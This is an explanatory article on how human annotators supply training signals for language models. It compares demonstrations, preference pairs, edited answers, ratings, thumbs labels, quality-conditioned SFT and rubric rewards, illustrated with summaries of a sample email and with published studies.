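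Human experts increasingly supply difficult tasks instead of answers. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, vendors helped prepare questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, and models produced the demonstrations. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on five sets of tasks that experts built for the data company Surge AI. Reinforcement learning on the software tasks raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a test of software engineering, from 86.9% to 92.1%. For this kind of training, experts have to specify what counts as success, and the model learns how to achieve it.

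### What laboratories don't disclose

These reports come from developers who chose to publish their methods, and they may not represent practice at the leading laboratories. Lambert writes that nobody outside those laboratories knows what balance of human and AI comparisons the latest models use. He also writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it, though NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closest.

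Price may also explain some of the shift to AI labels. Lambert notes that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models to avoid the trouble and expense of collecting human data. Their choice is evidence that AI labels are good enough for their purposes, but we can't infer from it whether a laboratory with a larger budget gets better results from people.

### The two jobs compared

The table describes the two jobs as a company might set them for human annotators, based on the published procedures and the experiments with flawed labels.

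| | Writing demonstrations | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One complete answer to a prompt | A choice between two answers or a ranking of several, sometimes with a grade for strength |
| Instructions | What a finished answer must contain and avoid, and when to skip a prompt | Which criterion wins when two conflict, and when to mark a tie |
| Skill | Clear writing and knowledge of the subject | Careful reading, enough knowledge to spot errors, and willingness to apply someone else's priorities |
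| Quality check | A reviewer approves, edits or rejects each answer, and the developer tests a model trained on the batch | The developer compares labels with trusted ones on test pairs and has annotators repeat some pairs |
| Typical failure | Many writers share a fault, or answers contain facts the model doesn't know | Annotators share a preference for something irrelevant, such as length, or apply the criteria unevenly |
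| Shelf life | Usually long, until facts change or the model writes better answers than the annotators | Often short, because a new model makes different mistakes, though varied old pairs can remain useful |

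## Edits, ratings and rubrics

Companies also pay annotators to correct a model's answer, score a single answer on a scale, or list the criteria a good answer must meet. The rule about ideal demonstrations and relative comparisons doesn't directly cover these tasks. The standard each label has to meet depends on how training uses it.

### Corrected answers

For Llama 3, Meta added an editing step to its comparisons. After choosing the better of two answers, an annotator could improve it by rewriting it or by giving the model feedback and asking it to try again. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), part of the preference data therefore ranked three answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

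Editing can expose a mistake that two answers share, which comparison alone can't do. With Tom's email, an annotator might prefer A to B and then change A's "18 May" to "8 May". The pair of A and B carries no information about the deadline because both give the wrong date, whereas A and its corrected version differ only in the date. When DPO trains on A and the corrected version, the words before the date cancel exactly because the model gives them the same probability in both.

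An edited answer only has to be better than the original to be the preferred answer in a pair, but it has to be good in absolute terms if developers also use it as a demonstration. Ranking every edit above its original assumes that editing always helps, which would be false if an annotator fixed the date but deleted Priya's name.

For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), researchers at NVIDIA had one group of annotators write feedback on model answers and another group edit the answers to address it. Early on, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they disliked. Those edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by about 33. The researchers suspect that editors found deleting text easier than writing it. They had some of the tasks redone and used the bad edits as rejected responses.

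They also excluded answers that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to fix, and those that most had rated not helpful, because they needed a complete rewrite. Editing suits answers like A, which are mostly right but have an identifiable fault.

The researchers then fine-tuned a model on 14,461 edited answers to revise answers using feedback. It returned about 30% of answers unchanged. They attribute this to the SFT loss, because an edit keeps most of the original words and a model that simply copies will predict nearly every token correctly. Copying A, for example, gets everything right except the date. They stopped the copying with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on pairs in which a good edit was preferred to either a bad edit or an unchanged answer. The overall benefit was small. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests, editing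 another model's answers raised their score from 86.4 to 87.0, well within the margin of error.

Edits can introduce a bias too. HelpSteer3's editors made programming answers 782 characters longer on average, often by adding comments and explanations. A reward model trained on pairs in which such edits are always preferred could learn to prefer longer code.

### Scores for single answers

A rating scores one answer on a fixed scale. To train a reward model on ratings, developers usually minimise the squared error

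(r(x, y) − s)²

where s is the annotator's rating. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this one changes if every score rises by 10, so ratings supply the absolute information that a preference pair leaves out. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), an annotator might give B a 0, A a 2 and the corrected summary a 4.

Ratings also require more consistency between annotators than comparisons do. If one annotator scores every answer a point higher than colleagues do, the extra point doesn't change which of two answers that person prefers, but it adds noise when a developer combines ratings from many people.

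In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and preferences for the same answers to find out which kind of label works better. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose between them and graded the strength of their preference from 1 to 3. The preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the differences in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons picked up differences that the five-point scale missed.

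The table shows how reward models trained on these labels scored on RewardBench.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Preferences, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7% |

In the weighted version, the researchers multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Llama 2's method, which requires a larger gap in scores for stronger preferences, did no better than ignoring strength.

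Ratings and weighted preferences were about equally useful. The combined model, trained first on ratings and then on preferences, had a small lead. That lead is plausible because each kind of label contains information the other lacks, but RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, so a score near 93% has a sampling error of roughly half a point.

A reward model trained on ratings is better suited to filtering demonstrations. Its scores mostly stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the rating scale, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. The best combined model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench and, as with other Bradley–Terry models, can be compared only among answers to the same prompt.

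Annotators could also declare that neither answer was valid when both were too bad to compare meaningfully. This option needs a clear definition. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later NVIDIA dataset, excludes any pair for which even one annotator chose this option. An annotator who considers any summary with a wrong deadline worthless would therefore remove the pair of A and B, even though the preference for A is sound.

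### Thumbs up or down

The simplest rating is a thumbs up or a thumbs down for one answer, which many chat products let users give. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a way to train a policy directly on such labels. They called it KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Let h be log(π/π_SFT), which measures how much more likely training has made an answer. Leaving out some weights, the two losses are

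thumbs up: 1 − σ(β(h − z))

thumbs down: 1 − σ(β(z − h))

Here z is a reference point that estimates how far the policy has moved from the SFT model on average. Training pushes h above z for answers with a thumbs up and below z for answers with a thumbs down.

Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. For much of this work they made the labels by splitting preference pairs, giving each chosen response a thumbs up and each rejected one a thumbs down. If a developer split the pair of A and B, A would get a thumbs up despite its wrong deadline. This does little harm at first, because h and z both start at zero, so training raises A and lowers B with equal force and the effects on their shared mistake roughly cancel.

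If a user sees only A and gives it a thumbs up because they liked the summary and never checked the date, the wrong deadline does not cancel out. Training then reinforces it, much as SFT would. A thumbs label therefore requires an absolute judgement, and annotators have to agree on how good an answer must be to pass. Even careful labels lose some information, because an annotator who rightly gives both A and B a thumbs down cannot record that A is better.

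### Demonstrations with a quality label

Developers can also use imperfect demonstrations by marking them as imperfect. In SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced in 2023, people rate a set of answers on several qualities. The developers train a model to predict these ratings and use it to rate a larger collection. They then fine-tune the policy on all the answers, including each answer's ratings in the input. When people use the finished model, the developers have it produce answers with top ratings by requesting those ratings.

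Suppose again that 10% of the summaries of Tom's email give the wrong deadline, a rate that ordinary SFT would teach the model to copy. If raters catch four out of five wrong deadlines and never mark down a correct one, then 90 correct summaries and 2 wrong ones out of every 100 get the top rating. A model asked for a top-rated summary should therefore give the wrong deadline about 2% of the time.

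Deleting the low-rated summaries would lower the error rate as much as labelling them, but labelling lets the model still learn from what they do well, such as fitting an email into two sentences. No individual answer has to be ideal, but the ratings must be accurate, and enough answers must deserve the top rating for the model to learn what such an answer looks like.

### Criteria for a summary

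A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) recommend criteria that are explicit, independent of one another and possible to check one at a time. The most fine-grained rubrics consist entirely of yes-or-no questions.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning. In one version of their method, a language model checks each criterion separately and the reward is

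(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A rubric for Tom's email might look like this. C is the summary that gets every fact right but runs to four sentences.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | Corrected A |
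|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new workshop date, 19 May | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the deadline for slides, 8 May | 1.0 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tells people to send slides to Priya | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tells people to book their own trains | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has no more than two sentences | 0.7 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mentions lunch | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
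| **Score** | | **0.77** | **0.30** | **0.84** | **1.00** |

A and C each fail one criterion, so they would tie if the criteria had equal weights. The person who writes this rubric decides which is better by giving the deadline more weight than the length.

Nobody has to write an ideal summary to train a model this way, but the criteria must be accurate and complete. If the person writing them misread the email and listed the deadline as 18 May, the reward would favour the wrong date in every summary the model wrote for this prompt. The list here has no criterion against invented facts, so a summary that made up a room number could still score 1.00.

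Only the relative quality of the answers matters for training. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for that prompt. With the weighted sum, a criterion that all 16 answers meet, or that all 16 fail, doesn't affect training.

### Expert answers against expert criteria

Gunjal and colleagues tested several uses of expert knowledge on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. In the runs that used the criteria, a language model acting as judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score.

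| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, used as demonstrations | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, with no criteria | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

This comparison is biased towards experts' criteria, so it may exaggerate their large advantage over experts' answers. HealthBench grades answers with the same kind of rubric that the physicians' criteria supplied in training. The training methods also differed, and even reinforcement learning without criteria beat the demonstrations. Gunjal and colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells training data. They describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than scoring against a reference answer, but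 the scores are only 0.3 points apart.

In a separate test, using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Including enough relevant criteria seems to have mattered more than weighting them precisely.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged answers much better with human-written criteria than with their own, although the table suggests that a model can write criteria as well as physicians can. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing any answers, and a senior reviewer combined their lists and removed anything subjective or unnecessary. Seven language models then judged 1,147 preference pairs. They picked the answer people preferred 39–57% of the time with no criteria, 47–60% with criteria they wrote themselves, and 73–85% with the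 human criteria.

The researchers chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests. But the examples show a real weakness in the model's criteria. One user asked what savings 120,000 would produce over 30 years and gave no interest rate. The human-written criteria required the answer to ask for the rate, but the model's criteria tested the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% scored higher than one that asked for it.

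Reference answers may explain much of the difference between the two studies. The best model-written criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment came from a model that had read a good answer, whereas the models in RubricBench had only the prompt. An expert's answer can therefore be worth paying for even if no model is trained to imitate it, because it helps whoever writes the criteria.

A judge can grade badly even with good criteria. In one RubricBench case, a judge noticed that both answers failed a mandatory requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria. Summary A's score of 0.77 has the same flaw, since anyone relying on that summary would send the slides late. A developer could fix this by giving zero to any summary with the wrong deadline.

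### How often graders agree

Annotators can still disagree when quality is broken into yes-or-no questions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. Usually two physicians graded each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

The physicians agreed about 78% of the time, compared with the 73% typical of comparisons. But they answered yes 77% of the time, so they would have agreed in about 65% of cases by chance. Their kappa was therefore roughly 0.36, lower than the 0.47 that CH-Wang and colleagues found for comparisons of long answers about a document. The tasks are too different to show that comparing is more reliable, but rubrics still need consistency checks.

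Teaching strict and lenient physicians to grade by the same standard would do little to reduce disagreement, because differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the rest came from the particular case or from chance. Missing context and ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Companies can therefore reduce some disagreement by writing clearer prompts, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

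### Answers a program can check

The simplest rubric has one criterion, that the final answer matches a known one. The annotator supplies a question and its correct answer, and a program grades the responses. This works for many mathematics problems, and programmers can similarly write tests for code. The answer key has to be exactly right, but nobody has to write or judge a full response.

The checking rule needs as much care as the answer key. If the correct deadline for slides is 8 May, a program that searches summaries for "8 May" would wrongly pass summary A, because "18 May" contains the same characters.

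### Workers who write all three

Some annotators now write the prompt, the ideal answer and the criteria for judging it. For *You Could Be Next*, a report for The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who do this kind of work. One of them, whom he calls Katya, joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data, where hundreds of people were inventing chatbot requests, writing an ideal response to each one, and listing in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) compares writing rubrics to designing the bar exam for lawyers.

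Writing the answer first can distort the criteria. An annotator whose ideal summary of Tom's email mentions lunch may make lunch a requirement, and then penalise an equally good summary that mentions the double-booked room instead. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues avoided this by having annotators write criteria before seeing any answers. But an expert may not notice what matters until they work out an answer. One compromise is to have a second expert answer the same prompt, then remove any criterion that a good alternative answer fails.

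Clients sometimes want only "stumpers", the workers' term for prompts that current models fail. This makes sense for reinforcement learning, because a model learns nothing from a prompt it always answers perfectly. It also learns nothing from a prompt if all its answers get the same low score, so the best prompts are those it sometimes gets right.

Stumpers are also hard to write, and the time allowed often shrinks. A retail specialist told Dzieza that the limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots to help her write the prompts, which the data companies forbid. Criteria written with a chatbot's help may have the same gaps as the model-written ones in RubricBench, even though the client has paid for an expert's judgement.

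High turnover probably also makes consistency harder. In an account excerpted by Longreads, a screenwriter describes being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Someone who changes projects every couple of weeks has little time to learn how a client wants to weigh accuracy against length.
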